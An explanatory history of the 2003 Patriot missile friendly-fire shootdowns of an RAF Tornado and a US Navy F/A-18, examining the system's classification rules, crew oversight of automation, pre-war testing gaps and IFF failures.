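# The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003: automated misclassification and the limits of pre-war testing

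## How Patriot sorts aircraft from missiles, and how such a system is tested

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March, which the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile (ARM), a missile that homes on a radar's emissions. The second was a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, shot down on 2 April, which the system had classified as a tactical ballistic missile (TBM), a short-range missile that flies mostly unpowered along an arc.

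The military calls such losses fratricide, and these two raise the question of whether pre-war testing missed the failure or found it to no effect. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied both incidents for the Army. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, Hawley reported that a series of operational tests had already revealed classification errors. How much those tests could have revealed depends on how Patriot works and on what each kind of test can reproduce.

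The Army fielded Patriot in the mid-1980s to defend against aircraft. From 1988 it also had a limited ability to hit ballistic missiles, and by 2003 the same radar and crews had to deal with both. Patriot remains the Army's main air and missile defence system, and *Patriot*, a reference page from the think tank CSIS, lists 18 countries that operate it.

### From radar echo to launch

A Patriot battery, or fire unit, has one radar, up to eight launchers and a van called the Engagement Control Station (ECS), from which the crew runs the battle. The U.S. Army field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) describes the radar's flat antenna, which has 5,161 elements and steers its beam electronically. One radar can therefore search for targets, track them and guide the battery's missiles.

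An echo from the search beam gives an object's position. When further echoes fit a single moving object, the computer opens a track, its running record of that object, and schedules more radar pulses to update it. The computer calculates speed, heading and rate of descent from successive positions. The ECS then sends the track by data link to the battalion's command van, the Information and Coordination Central (ICC), whose computer tries to match it with tracks from other batteries, neighbouring battalions and the brigade above. If it finds a match, the battery receives any identification history the other units hold, according to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a manual that predates the missile-defence upgrades. A battery without a working data link has only its own radar and whatever it hears by voice radio.

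Some tracks are false, meaning that no real object is there or that the reported motion doesn't match any real object's. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) attributes the F/A-18 shootdown to a false track caused by electromagnetic interference.

The software next classifies the track as a type such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile. Identification is a separate task that sorts tracks into friends, hostiles and unknowns. The two are easy to confuse, partly because they share evidence. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the public summary of the British inquiry, explains that Patriot picks out hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an IFF challenge.

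In identification friend or foe (IFF), the radar's interrogator sends a radio challenge, and a transponder aboard the aircraft answers it. Of the several modes, Mode 1 uses an unencrypted code, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, while Mode 4 is encrypted. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The lack of a valid reply is much harder to interpret, because the target may be a missile, which has no transponder, or a friendly jet whose transponder has failed, or the battery may not have loaded the current codes. The British board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the Tornado's classification as an anti-radiation missile, so a missing reply can affect what type of target the system reports as well as whether it identifies the target as friendly.

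The ECS consoles display the result of this process as a symbol on a map-like scope. The operators cannot see the object itself, but they can select the symbol with a cursor, call up the object's altitude, threat level and flight-path history, and send another IFF challenge. They can also assign it a different identity or drop the track.

The software ranks threatening tracks in a "to-be-engaged queue". Either a crew member or the computer can initiate a launch. The command travels to a launcher by fibre-optic cable or radio, and the radar picks up the departing missile and guides it. Older Patriot missiles relay the target's reflected radar signal to the ground, where the ECS computer calculates the final steering. The newer PAC-3 missile carries its own seeker and destroys its target by collision, so it can strike an object other than the one the crew thought they were shooting at.

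### Who can stop a launch

An air defence officer and an enlisted assistant operate the ECS consoles, and a third soldier handles communications. Under the U.S. Army's 1987 manual, one console operator initiates and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure the battery does not engage friendly aircraft.

The crew has three commands to prevent or stop an engagement with a single target. "Engage hold" prevents an automatic launch. "Cease fire" stops further launches but lets a missile already in the air continue, while "hold fire" also destroys the missile in flight. The crew can also put launchers on standby, which prevents them from firing. The most drastic option is to switch off the radar, which ends all tracking and destroys every Patriot missile in the air.

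The ICC has a similar pair of consoles but no radar. A tactical director and an assistant work there, according to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a U.S. Army handbook chapter. They see each battery's status and the tracks it reports (for up to six batteries, in the 1987 manual). They can resolve conflicting identifications, order an engagement or override an automatic one. All of this depends on the communication links. The battalion can intervene most when a battery is under the ICC's direct control, less when the battery operates on its own with voice contact, and least when it operates autonomously with no contact.

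The battalion's role also depends on the type of target. According to the U.S. Army's 1997 manual, the ICC software works out which targets to engage, in what order and with which battery, except when the targets are ballistic missiles. *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to a US Army history of the 1991 Gulf War, similarly describes the battalion as normally controlling the fight against aircraft, while a battery could find, identify and destroy a missile on its own. When the software classifies a track as a missile, the decision therefore tends to move from the battalion to the van, which has fewer people and less information.

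### Three kinds of target

That arrangement makes sense because an aircraft usually leaves time for repeated IFF challenges and for a call to someone who knows which friendly flights are in the area, while a ballistic missile does not. The Iraqi Scuds of 1991 stayed in the air for about seven minutes and came down at roughly six times the speed of sound, and Patriot's computer fired, or gave the signal to fire, less than a minute before impact. Satellite warning could alert the crew that a missile was coming, but the engagement still had to fit into that last stretch.

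An anti-radiation missile homes in on the battery's own radar. Crews could set out decoys a few hundred metres to one side. They could also stop transmitting, which removes the signal the missile follows but leaves the battery unable to defend itself or anyone else. The remaining option is to shoot, which the rules treat as self-defence. Even "weapons hold", the most restrictive of Patriot's firing states, permits fire in self-defence without a formal order. The Ministry of Defence said the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, while Hawley, writing in 2007, gave less than ten seconds for the same engagement. Either figure leaves little time for consultation.

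How could software take a crewed jet for one of these weapons? Classification rules compare measurements with preset limits. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a rule labels a track an anti-radiation missile when four conditions hold together:

*closing on the radar* AND *descending* AND *faster than some speed v* AND *no IFF reply*

An anti-radiation missile heading for the battery meets all four criteria, but so does a fast jet with a failed transponder that begins its descent towards a nearby airfield. Tighter limits on speed or dive angle would exclude more aircraft, but also any missile that flies outside them, and missile types differ a good deal. According to the Ministry of Defence, the criteria in Patriot's computer were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent.

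A jet may resemble a missile only briefly. When it turns or levels off, its track stops fitting the rule, and the software can reclassify it. The British board thought this would probably have happened to the Tornado if the Patriot crew had delayed firing.

This explanation works less well for ballistic missiles. Even a crude rule should distinguish a fighter from something falling at six times the speed of sound. A false track is a more plausible cause of that misclassification, since its apparent speed and angle need not match those of any real aircraft.

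Engineers wrote these rules by hand, whereas a machine-learning classifier would have learned them from examples. The computer described in the 1997 manual was modest, with two processors, a 6-megahertz clock and 512K of main memory. Crews loaded specific values and weights before operations began, and the programs applied them to each track. Hawley's 2017 essay calls Patriot's engagement algorithms "brittle", meaning they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The detailed criteria are not public. The Army left the weights out of its 1987 manual and kept them in a classified companion volume, and the British summary gives no thresholds. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how narrowly the Tornado met the test, though they know what sort of evidence counted against it.

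### Automatic and semi-automatic mode

Whether Patriot fires on a target it has classified depends partly on the operating mode. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when a person authorises the launch. In automatic mode, whose logic came from an earlier anti-ballistic missile system, it fires unless a person stops it, so a crew that hesitates may allow a launch. Both modes use the same classification rules, so the choice of mode does not affect whether a target is misclassified.

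Hawley argues that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for direct human participation, and that they need more automation than semi-automatic mode provides. But in 1991 many batteries switched to a manual mode in which the computer did its normal calculations and a crew member launched the missile when prompted, so human launch was feasible against Scuds at least some of the time. It is less clear whether the crew member could judge anything in the seconds available, since the prompt and most of the evidence for it came from the same computer. According to the British account of the Tornado engagement, the crew launched the missile, which suggests that human authorisation alone is a weak safeguard against misclassification.

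### What tests can reproduce

The Pentagon divides testing into developmental and operational. In developmental testing, engineers check whether hardware and software meet their specifications and fix what does not. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the weapon under conditions as realistic as the testers can make them. The formal operational test, called initial operational test and evaluation (IOT&E), comes before full production. The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) assesses the results and reports to Congress every year.

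In practice the categories overlap. DOT&E's *PATRIOT PAC-3 Missile System*, from its fiscal 1998 report, describes a programme that combined developmental and operational objectives where possible and tested each upgrade alone, then as part of a complete configuration. One operational test in 1996 used a simulator, battalion field exercises and a live firing at several targets at once, methods that can miss quite different problems.

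Live flight tests exercise the physical weapon, including its rocket motor, guidance link, seeker and warhead. They are few and expensive, and the people running the range know what the target is and roughly when it will appear. Some tests involve no target, such as the first two flights of the PAC-3 missile, in September and December 1997. Both were controlled flights with no intercept planned, and the second missile flew without its seeker. Even a successful shot at a drone mostly shows that Patriot can hit what its crew shoots at. It provides very little evidence of how often the software would mislabel friendly aircraft, because testers don't fire at crewed aircraft.

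To measure that, testers need many friendly aircraft flying ordinary routes past a working battery, with the launches simulated. A field exercise can supply this, along with real radios, real data links and other radars nearby. But it will include only the faults that planners schedule or that occur by chance. If every transponder works that day, testers learn nothing about how the battery would treat a jet whose transponder has failed.

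The flight mission simulator fills some of the gap. It is a hardware-in-the-loop simulator, which feeds artificial targets into real Patriot computers and consoles. Testers can repeat a scenario with one thing changed, or let a crew fire on a simulated friendly jet without endangering anyone. They can also present many threats at once, which is why DOT&E pressed for combining live firings with the simulator. But testers can see how the software labels a descending aircraft with no IFF reply only if the scenario includes one, and interference between neighbouring radars can produce a false track only if the simulator models it.

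Crews are harder to reproduce in a test than targets. An operational test measures soldiers and equipment together, and if the soldiers are poorly trained, the result may reveal little about either. Hawley's 2007 review cites a 1990 study he wrote with a colleague, which examined a sample of operational tests and found that inadequate preparation of the participants was one of the most frequent reasons for test failure. He also criticises testers' reliance on questionnaires, because operators who are new to a function cannot report problems they do not know they have.

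Hawley wrote in 2017 that most serious evaluation in the acquisition process takes place shortly before a formal milestone, when the design is nearly complete and little time or money is left to change it. Even if testers find a real fault at that stage, the weapon can go forward with it. Hawley's 2007 review of the Patriot record found that officials commonly treated the human-performance problems found in testing as isolated training issues to fix later, and that most of those fixes never came.

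## What testing covered and what it showed before 2003

### From Safeguard to the Scuds

The engagement rules in Patriot's automatic mode predate Patriot. An engineer at the prime contractor told Hawley, who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, that the rules came from Safeguard, the first American anti-ballistic-missile system to enter service.

The Army operated Safeguard only briefly, in the 1970s. It was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, and the computer controlled most of the battle once it had permission to engage. Hawley considers this design reasonable because tolerance for mistakes in a nuclear war is very high and no returning fighters fly at that altitude. Patriot works in the lower atmosphere, where misclassification is much more likely because friendly aircraft, hostile aircraft, missiles and clutter all appear on the same radar.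 Hawley thinks the Army never fully grasped this difference.

The inherited mode also gave crews few chances to influence the software's decisions leading up to a launch, although they could stop the launch itself.

Hawley took part in a series of Patriot development studies from the late 1970s until the Army began fielding the system in January 1984. Some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the default, but the studies supported the opposite view, at least for conventional aircraft, because the classification rules were too brittle. A rule built on preset limits returns a definite label even when the evidence is mixed, so the crew has to resolve the doubtful cases. That requires both time and expertise, and automatic mode takes away much of the time. In its first guidance, the Army therefore told units not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the software because it was available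 and because some Cold War situations might have called for it.

In the 1991 Gulf War, some batteries switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds, although many others still had a crew member launch. Hawley mentions "a number of anecdotal reports" of close calls with friendly aircraft, which he attributes to classification and identification errors in automatic mode. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in that war. Hawley gives no count, dates or units for the close calls, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often the software erred. But they described the kind of error seen in the 2003 shootdowns, in a similar setting, twelve years earlier.

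The Army was confident after the war. Hawley wrote in 2007 that Patriot's organisational culture came to emphasise "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Users still believed the software would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army also cut training for Patriot crews and staffed the vans with less experienced people.

In 1992 Hawley was working on a command-and-control project at Fort Bliss, the Texas base that housed the Army's air defence school. He urged system and training developers to be cautious with automatic mode but, by his own account, "got nowhere". He then wrote a paper, *The Human Side of Automation*, which applied existing research on people and automated machines to air defence. That research shows fairly consistently that long stretches of correct operation make operators complacent, and that people who only monitor a machine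 are slow to notice a fault and slower to take over. They also need more training than manual operators, since they must understand the machine well enough to know when it is wrong.

The paper stayed unpublished, the project ended late that year, and Hawley moved to other work. After the 2003 shootdowns he gave a copy to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. One of the inquiry's technical specialists told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". This is Hawley's recollection about his own paper, so some caution is fair. The prediction was also general. It concerned how crews would behave when the software erred, and a developer reading it in 1992 would still have needed tests to learn which aircraft the software was likely to mislabel, and why.

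### The tests of the 1990s

The Army tested each Patriot upgrade before fielding it. A package of quick improvements based on Gulf War experience went through a combined developmental and operational test in 1992 and a follow-on test in 1993. *Test and Evaluation Plan (TEP) for the Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3) Configuration-2* (Ash, Coard and colleagues, 1996) lists the shortcomings that the follow-on test identified: the time needed to set up, pack up and reload a battery, and the performance of remote launchers. Misclassification is not on the list, but the 1993 test dealt only with suitability, meaning whether troops can keep the equipment running in the field, so the omission is little evidence that Patriot classified targets correctly.

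The larger upgrade was PAC-3, which the Army introduced in three steps called configurations. Configuration 2 is most relevant to the Tornado shootdown because it added software meant to make Patriot less vulnerable to anti-radiation missiles. According to Ash and colleagues, the software would use flight-profile and other classification data to identify these missiles in flight and the aircraft that might be carrying them.

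The operational test of Configuration 2 took place at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico and at Fort Bliss in May and June 1996. Ordinary soldiers from a reduced battalion ran field exercises in which live targets flew past but nobody fired at them. Crews also took turns on the flight mission simulator, and in the live firing two Patriot missiles were to engage two targets. The evaluators planned to score the proportion of targets that the system evaluated correctly, with one measure for ballistic missiles and another for all other targets, and they gave these measures priority.

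Testers had thought to measure classification before 2003. On paper, the 1996 test had the right measure and the right method, using live aircraft without firing at them. DOT&E later called the test successful but gave no classification scores and did not say how many of the aircraft acted as friendly ones.

Some features of the test plan made problems easier to miss. The evaluators compared the new configuration with the previous one as well as with the formal requirements, and one of their main objectives was to check that the upgrade made nothing worse. A fault that both versions shared would not count as a loss. The plan also scored how well a battery survived simulated anti-radiation missile attacks. Broad criteria for identifying missiles raise that score, because a battery that treats every doubtful track as an incoming missile will rarely let a real one through. Aircraft mistaken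 for missiles lower only the classification score for aircraft, and the effect shows only if enough of the aircraft look doubtful.

Third, Ash and colleagues treated mission performance, survivability and reliability as critical issues, but put human performance and interoperability (the exchange of data with other units) on a lower tier of "additional" issues. Both of these turned out to matter a great deal in 2003. Hawley complained more generally in 2007 that the Army classed soldier performance as a matter of support rather than of system performance.

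### The developmental flights and a warning in 2001

The PAC-3 programme made 11 developmental flights between September 1997 and October 2001, all listed in *Patriot PAC-3 Operational Test* (2002), a press release from the Missile Defense Agency, which then managed the programme. The first two flights had no targets. The other nine involved 13 targets: seven ballistic missiles or stand-ins for them, three cruise missiles and three aircraft. The most complex flight, in March 2001, had two targets and three interceptors in the air at once.

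Older PAC-2 missiles destroyed three of the 13 targets. The new PAC-3 missile engaged the other ten and destroyed nine, missing only a ballistic missile in July 2001. Another PAC-3 destroyed a full-scale jet in the same flight test. The agency counted all 11 flight tests as successes, including the one with the miss.

The missile had a very good record of hitting targets in these tests, but the tests listed included no friendly aircraft for the system to recognise and not fire on.

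In March 2001 DOT&E released its annual report on Pentagon weapons testing, which Boese summarised for the Arms Control Association in *Pentagon Report Highlights Hurdles for Missile Defenses*. PAC-3 had by then made six intercepts in six attempts, which matches the Missile Defense Agency's list. But only one of those flights had used a missile representative of the production version, and five of the intercepts were against targets that DOT&E considered only partly representative of real threats. Tests of the ground system had gone less well, revealing "high priority" problems in identifying, classifying, discriminating and tracking targets. DOT&E wanted these fixed before the Army fielded the new ground equipment.

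This is the most direct public sign, outside Hawley's own work, that testers knew of classification problems before the war. Boese's summary doesn't specify which objects the system was confusing. In missile defence, "discriminating" usually means telling a warhead from the debris around it, so some of these problems may have had nothing to do with aircraft. It is also unclear from the summary how many of them the Army had fixed by 2003. Still, the warning shows that the Pentagon's own test office considered classification an unresolved problem two years before the shootdowns.

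### The operational test of 2002

PAC-3's formal IOT&E ran from February to September 2002 and included four live firings, all by soldiers of the same Fort Bliss battalion.

The first test, on 16 February, most resembled an air battle. The targets were a full-size QF-4 jet drone jamming the radar, a smaller drone aircraft, and a small drone standing in for a cruise missile. Patriot destroyed the QF-4 and missed the other two. The Missile Defense Agency's *PAC-3 Test Conducted, Targets Intercepted* (2002), issued after the next flight, explains both misses. A PAC-3 missed the mock cruise missile because the ground computer had sent it an inaccurate cue. An older PAC-2 missed the smaller aircraft because the ground radar developed a fault in the last critical second.

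On 21 March the crew faced a ballistic missile and a drone aircraft at the same time, to simulate an air raid during a missile attack. The crew shot down both, but a second PAC-3 missile due to follow the first did not leave its launcher, which had lost power.

Classification was an announced objective of the last two flights. According to the Missile Defense Agency's *PAC-3 Test Conducted* (2002), the 25 April flight was meant to show that Patriot could properly classify two ballistic missiles arriving together and destroy both. One interceptor hit its target, but the other failed to launch. The final flight, on 30 May at Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, used a single target with a separating warhead. According to the agency's *PAC-3 Test Successful* (2002), Patriot had to classify this fast object with a faint radar echo as a tactical ballistic missile and tell the warhead from the debris.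 It intercepted the target, but a second interceptor again failed to launch.

These two flights tested whether Patriot would correctly classify a ballistic missile, but they could not test whether it would mistake an aircraft for one. Software that classified every track as a ballistic missile would have passed the classification part of both flights.

The four flights had eight targets: four ballistic missiles, one mock cruise missile and three drone aircraft. None of the agency's announcements mentions a friendly aircraft. Patriot faced six aircraft targets in the developmental and operational flights combined, too few to show much about error rates. If the software had labelled all six correctly, the result would still have been consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true error rate as high as 39 per cent. Showing that the rate was below 1 per cent would have taken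 about 300 independent passes without an error, far more than flight tests could provide.

People noticed a different kind of failure at the time. *PAC-3 Production to Continue Despite Program Shortcomings* (Boese, 2002) reported problems in all four operational flights. PAC-3 missiles destroyed two of their five assigned targets and hit a third without destroying it. Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran the Pentagon's missile defence programmes, called the problems "not severe" on 20 June and recommended fielding PAC-3 as soon as possible because the United States had nothing equivalent. Another programme official saw no systemic fault in the missile or the ground equipment. Mike Trotsky, a vice-president at the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, likewise told FlightGlobal, "Eighty per cent of the issues had nothing to do with the missiles."

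That defence of Lockheed Martin's missile was probably fair, but it also meant that most of the trouble lay in the equipment that tracks and classifies targets and launches the missiles. In the February miss, the ground computer had given an interceptor wrong information about its target's location. Nobody has publicly connected that fault with the false tracks that crews later saw in Iraq and Kuwait, and it may be unrelated. But the argument that summer was about whether PAC-3 could hit its targets, and people paid much less attention to how reliably the ground system tracked and classified objects in the air.

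DOT&E's *Annual Report FY 2002* judged the IOT&E, together with earlier developmental and lethality tests, adequate to assess Patriot "against a set of existing and postulated threats". The details went into a classified report to Congress in October 2002. The public wording covers only threats, and a test adequate for that purpose can still be a poor test of how the system handles friendly aircraft. The follow-on flights that the annual report describes also focused on threats, with ballistic missiles and a cruise missile as targets. The first was due in May 2003.

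### What a one-battery test cannot show

The flight mission simulator could have supplied the friendly aircraft that the live firings lacked, but the Army had only one for the IOT&E, so testers could examine only one battery at a time. DOT&E disclosed this after the war in its fiscal 2004 entry on Patriot, *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*. It also acknowledged there that the IOT&E, like the war, had revealed "significant problems" with Patriot.

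Some faults can occur only when two or more batteries operate together. In any pair, the two radars can interfere with each other, or the two computers can produce different results for the same object. Two batteries form one pair, while six, the number that one battalion post could handle according to the 1987 manual, form 15.

Patriot radars can interfere with each other because they transmit in the same band. Energy from one can reach another's receiver, directly or by reflection, and the second radar may treat it as an echo of its own signal. If several such signals line up, the computer can open a track on an object that isn't there. A simulator connected to one battery will show this only if its programmers included interference from other radars.

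Conflicting tracks are a subtler problem. Suppose two batteries follow the same jet and one of their radars is misaligned by one degree. If the jet is 60 kilometres away, that radar will report its position about a kilometre off. The battalion's computer must determine whether the two tracks represent one jet or two. If it treats them as two, the extra track may lack the IFF reply that the first battery received, so a friendly jet also appears as a second, unidentified aircraft. If it wrongly merges the tracks of two different aircraft, a hostile aircraft can be labelled friendly. The computer has to make this choice more often when the sky is crowded.

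When only one battery is on the simulator, the battalion staff have no reports from different batteries to compare or reconcile. Testers therefore can't learn whether the staff would notice that only one of five radars can see an alleged missile, or whether they could act on that before a launch.

Field exercises offer some of this, and the 1996 test had included them at battalion level. But test ranges seldom reproduce crowded airspace with aircraft from several services and countries. DOT&E complained in the introduction to its 2002 report that the individual services' ranges were too limited and too poorly connected to test weapons consistently in joint operations. The complaint covered the whole Pentagon, but the problem mattered more for Patriot than for most weapons because Patriot's worst error is shooting down another service's aircraft.

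### What the tests had already found

Hawley's 2007 review gives more reason than DOT&E's account to think that affordable testing could have exposed the failures behind the shootdowns. Hawley wrote that a series of operational tests had indicated that Patriot's automated engagement logic was prone to misclassifying tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and information about it did not reach operator training, unit procedures or battle command practices. Users never heard about the errors, or if they did, "little effective responsive action was taken."

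Hawley had good access to the evidence. He and his colleagues spent much of 2004 reading the documents of the official inquiries, some of them classified, and interviewing people at Fort Bliss. They later went through Patriot test reports back to the 1980s. But he doesn't name the tests, give error rates or say which kinds of target the software confused. His 2017 essay repeats that "some of the same kinds of incidents" as in 2003 had occurred in operational tests after the Gulf War, but it isn't independent confirmation because he wrote it himself. The 2001 DOT&E warning is a separate source that partly supports his account, and no public source contradicts it.

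The two accounts are compatible if they concern different errors. A false track caused by interfering radars needs more than one radar, so the 2002 simulator tests were poorly suited to finding it. Mislabelling a real jet as an anti-radiation missile needs only one battery, one aircraft on a suitable descent and no valid IFF reply, and a single simulator can present that scenario repeatedly. The shortage of simulators therefore partly excuses testers for missing the kind of error behind the Hornet's loss, but is a much weaker excuse for missing the kind behind the Tornado's. Neither Hawley nor DOT&E ties a particular test result to either shootdown, so this distinction is an inference from how the system works.

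Known errors led to little change partly because the developers expected more technology to solve them. They pursued artificial intelligence and ways of recognising aircraft without a transponder reply. Another reason was that the Army assumed crews would catch whatever the software got wrong, which Hawley says no test ever checked.

The assumption that crews would catch the software's errors was a large one to leave unchecked. If the software labeled one friendly aircraft in 100 as a missile and crews caught nine in ten of these errors, Patriot would wrongly engage one friendly aircraft in 1,000. If crews caught none, it would engage one in 100. Testing the software alone could not show which case was closer to the truth, and there were good reasons to fear the worse one. Crews got most of their evidence from the same computer that had made the mistake, and their training encouraged them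 to trust it and react fast.

Testers could have checked this with just one simulator and one van. They could have simulated friendly jets that they knew the software would mislabel, without warning the crews, and counted how many the crews refused to shoot. Hawley's review suggests why nobody did. Developers had never worked out which tasks automation left to the operators or whether people could reasonably perform them. The Army's human-factors specialists, Hawley's own community, kept assessing displays and controls and handing out questionnaires as if Patriot were still operated manually. Test results showed signs of trouble, but the specialists never discussed in their reports whether crews could really supervise the automation.

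Other weapon programmes had the same problem. DOT&E's 2002 report lists the "failure of feedback loops" among the common causes of poor weapon performance, by which it meant that programmes did not act on what they learned from tests. Its example was the Joint Standoff Weapon, a Navy glide bomb. A test report had recommended studying whether to correct an error in how the bomb estimated wind. Nobody acted on the recommendation, and bombs missed their targets in Iraq in January 2001.

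### The weakness of IFF

A working IFF (identification friend or foe) reply can protect a friendly aircraft even when a classification rule is badly written. By 2003 the Pentagon had reason to doubt that it could rely on IFF replies.

Mode 4 is part of an identification system called Mark XII. An early review by the GAO, Congress's audit office, described Mark XII as the only secure identification system available and noted that it had limitations. In the mid-1990s a DoD Combat Identification Task Force, chaired by the engineer Robert Everett, reported on how American forces tell friend from foe. One appendix to its report is titled "CJCS Communication on Mark XII Mode 4 Reliability". The title gives no failure rate, but it suggests that Mode 4's reliability had become a concern for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (CJCS), the country's most senior military officer. After the war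 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, noted that Mode 4 had already performed poorly in many training exercises.

Even a small failure rate matters when most of the aircraft in the sky are friendly. If 1,000 friendly aircraft pass a battery and 1 per cent fail to answer its identification query, and two hostile aircraft also pass without answering, ten of the 12 silent aircraft are friendly. Silence is then a poor reason to treat an aircraft as hostile, and a rule that counts it towards classifying an aircraft as a missile will mostly affect friendly aircraft.

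GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (2001) examined the Pentagon's efforts to prevent friendly fire and found that they lacked an overall plan. Friendly fire had caused about 24 per cent of American deaths in the 1991 war, and in 1994 friendly forces had shot down two Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq. GAO wanted an "enterprise architecture", a blueprint showing which identification systems the services needed and how they would work together. A first attempt in 1994 had left out air defence sites, among other things, and the services never adopted it. A second, begun in January 2000, excluded fire from the ground at aircraft. It was supposed to cost $10 million, but only the Air Force had budgeted any money for it, $2 million.

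The omission was understandable, because ground-to-air fire made up only 3 per cent of the friendly-fire incidents in 1991, while 61 per cent were between ground forces. Planners with little money might well start with the larger category. But the 1991 figures could not show how a more automated Patriot force would perform in busier airspace, and they came from a war in which Patriot had been lucky, if the reports of close calls are right. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations and, according to GAO's record of their progress, completed the blueprint at the end of 2003.

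## The Tornado shot down on 22 March 2003

ZG710 was a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado GR4A whose identification transponder had failed without its crew's knowledge. On the third day of coalition air strikes, it was the second of a pair of jets returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) identifies the crew as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator.

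### The engagement

The mission had gone as planned, according to the Ministry of Defence. Back in Kuwaiti airspace, the crew ran their checks and noted that the IFF switches were set correctly. Main then began descending to the base, from 23,000 feet according to The Times.

The crew of a US Army Patriot battery were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had engaged one the day before and were now monitoring up to 50 tracks, FlightGlobal (2004) reported. A symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile (ARM) coming directly towards them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, got no reply and launched in self-defence. Their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, about 25 kilometres from the battery, and killed both men aboard instantly. Neither had started to eject.

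Accounts differ on the date because of the time difference between Britain and Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence gives the time as 2348 on 22 March, or 0248 on 23 March in Kuwait. The first time is in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which matched British time that week. Flight International (2004), among others, uses the local date.

An RAF Board of Inquiry investigated in parallel with the US Army and had the flight recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries. The inquiry took 12 months; the target was 14 weeks. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*, published in 2007, attributes the delay to a study of the aircraft's IFF system by the defence research company QinetiQ and to trouble getting American technical data in a usable format. The Ministry of Defence published a summary on 14 May 2004.

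The Board listed eight contributory factors without ranking them, so a fault that made the shootdown possible may appear beside one that barely affected its likelihood. A useful test of each factor is whether the Tornado would probably have survived if that factor alone had been different.

### The missing IFF reply

The Board was most certain about the transponder. A working transponder alone would have saved the aircraft, because a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the missile label that led to the engagement.

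The Board considered a power supply failure the most likely reason the IFF did not respond, and such a failure might not have triggered the cockpit warning. It ruled out external damage and found that the navigator had not switched the IFF off, by accident or on purpose.

Ground crew tested ZG710's Mode 4 IFF before engine start, and it passed. An RAF Regiment unit with Rapier anti-aircraft missiles regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft and logged no fault. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any challenge during the mission. In his MIT master's thesis on the accident, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) suggests that the Rapier crew may not have challenged the jet, may have missed its failure to respond, or may have had faulty equipment. He also asks why no controller reported the lack of response later in the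 flight.

If the IFF fault was present from take-off, a single radio call could have warned the crew. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off. He also recommended that the cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. According to FlightGlobal, the RAF planned to fit new IFF equipment to all its GR4s by mid-2007.

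The Board also criticised the instructions for flying without IFF as misleading. Clearer instructions alone would not have saved this aircraft, because Main and Williams had no reason to consult them.

The battery's Mode 4 IFF interrogator worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1. The Board concluded that this made the accident more likely, and McCarthy calls Mode 1 a double-check that the battery lacked. But loading the codes would have saved the Tornado only if its fault was confined to Mode 4. If a power failure disabled the whole transponder, as the Board's explanation suggests, the aircraft could not have answered in Mode 1 either. The ground check covered only Mode 4, so it did not establish whether Mode 1 worked.

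### Criteria for missiles worldwide

Without an IFF reply, the software classified the track largely by how it flew, using broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles. The Board thought these criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that Patriot's targeting was so generic that many coalition aircraft could meet its criteria.

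On this account, the software applied its criteria as written, so the label could have passed a developmental test that compared the software's output with the specification.

The Army may not have needed new software to fix the criteria. McCarthy writes that the crew could have entered narrower criteria by hand at their console if battalion headquarters had told them to. He gives no source, but this fits the Army's 1997 manual, under which crews loaded specific values before operations. He blames the battalion for not sending the instruction, which it could have passed by radio.

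Narrower criteria would probably have saved the Tornado, but that depends on how closely its descent resembled the flight of the missiles Iraq actually had. The figures for the Tornado's descent and the missiles' flight are not public.

Iraq fired no ARMs at coalition ground systems during the war, and its air force never joined the fighting, according to The Times. Planners could not fairly be expected to know that on the third day. But aircraft normally launch such missiles, so a controller who could see that no Iraqi aircraft were flying had good reason to doubt the ARM label. The crew in the van had no direct view of the wider airspace.

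### The decision to fire

The rules of engagement let the crew fire based on the ARM label and the unanswered challenge. The Board judged the rules "not robust enough" to protect a friendly aircraft in this position. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, the battery was under "weapons tight", which restricts fire to targets identified as hostile. This restriction did not protect the Tornado, because the ARM label counted as a hostile identification.

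A rule requiring independent evidence before firing probably would have saved the aircraft, since the battery had none. But the rule would also have left the battery exposed to a real anti-radiation missile. The Army could not discount that risk in March 2003, though it is easy to do so now.

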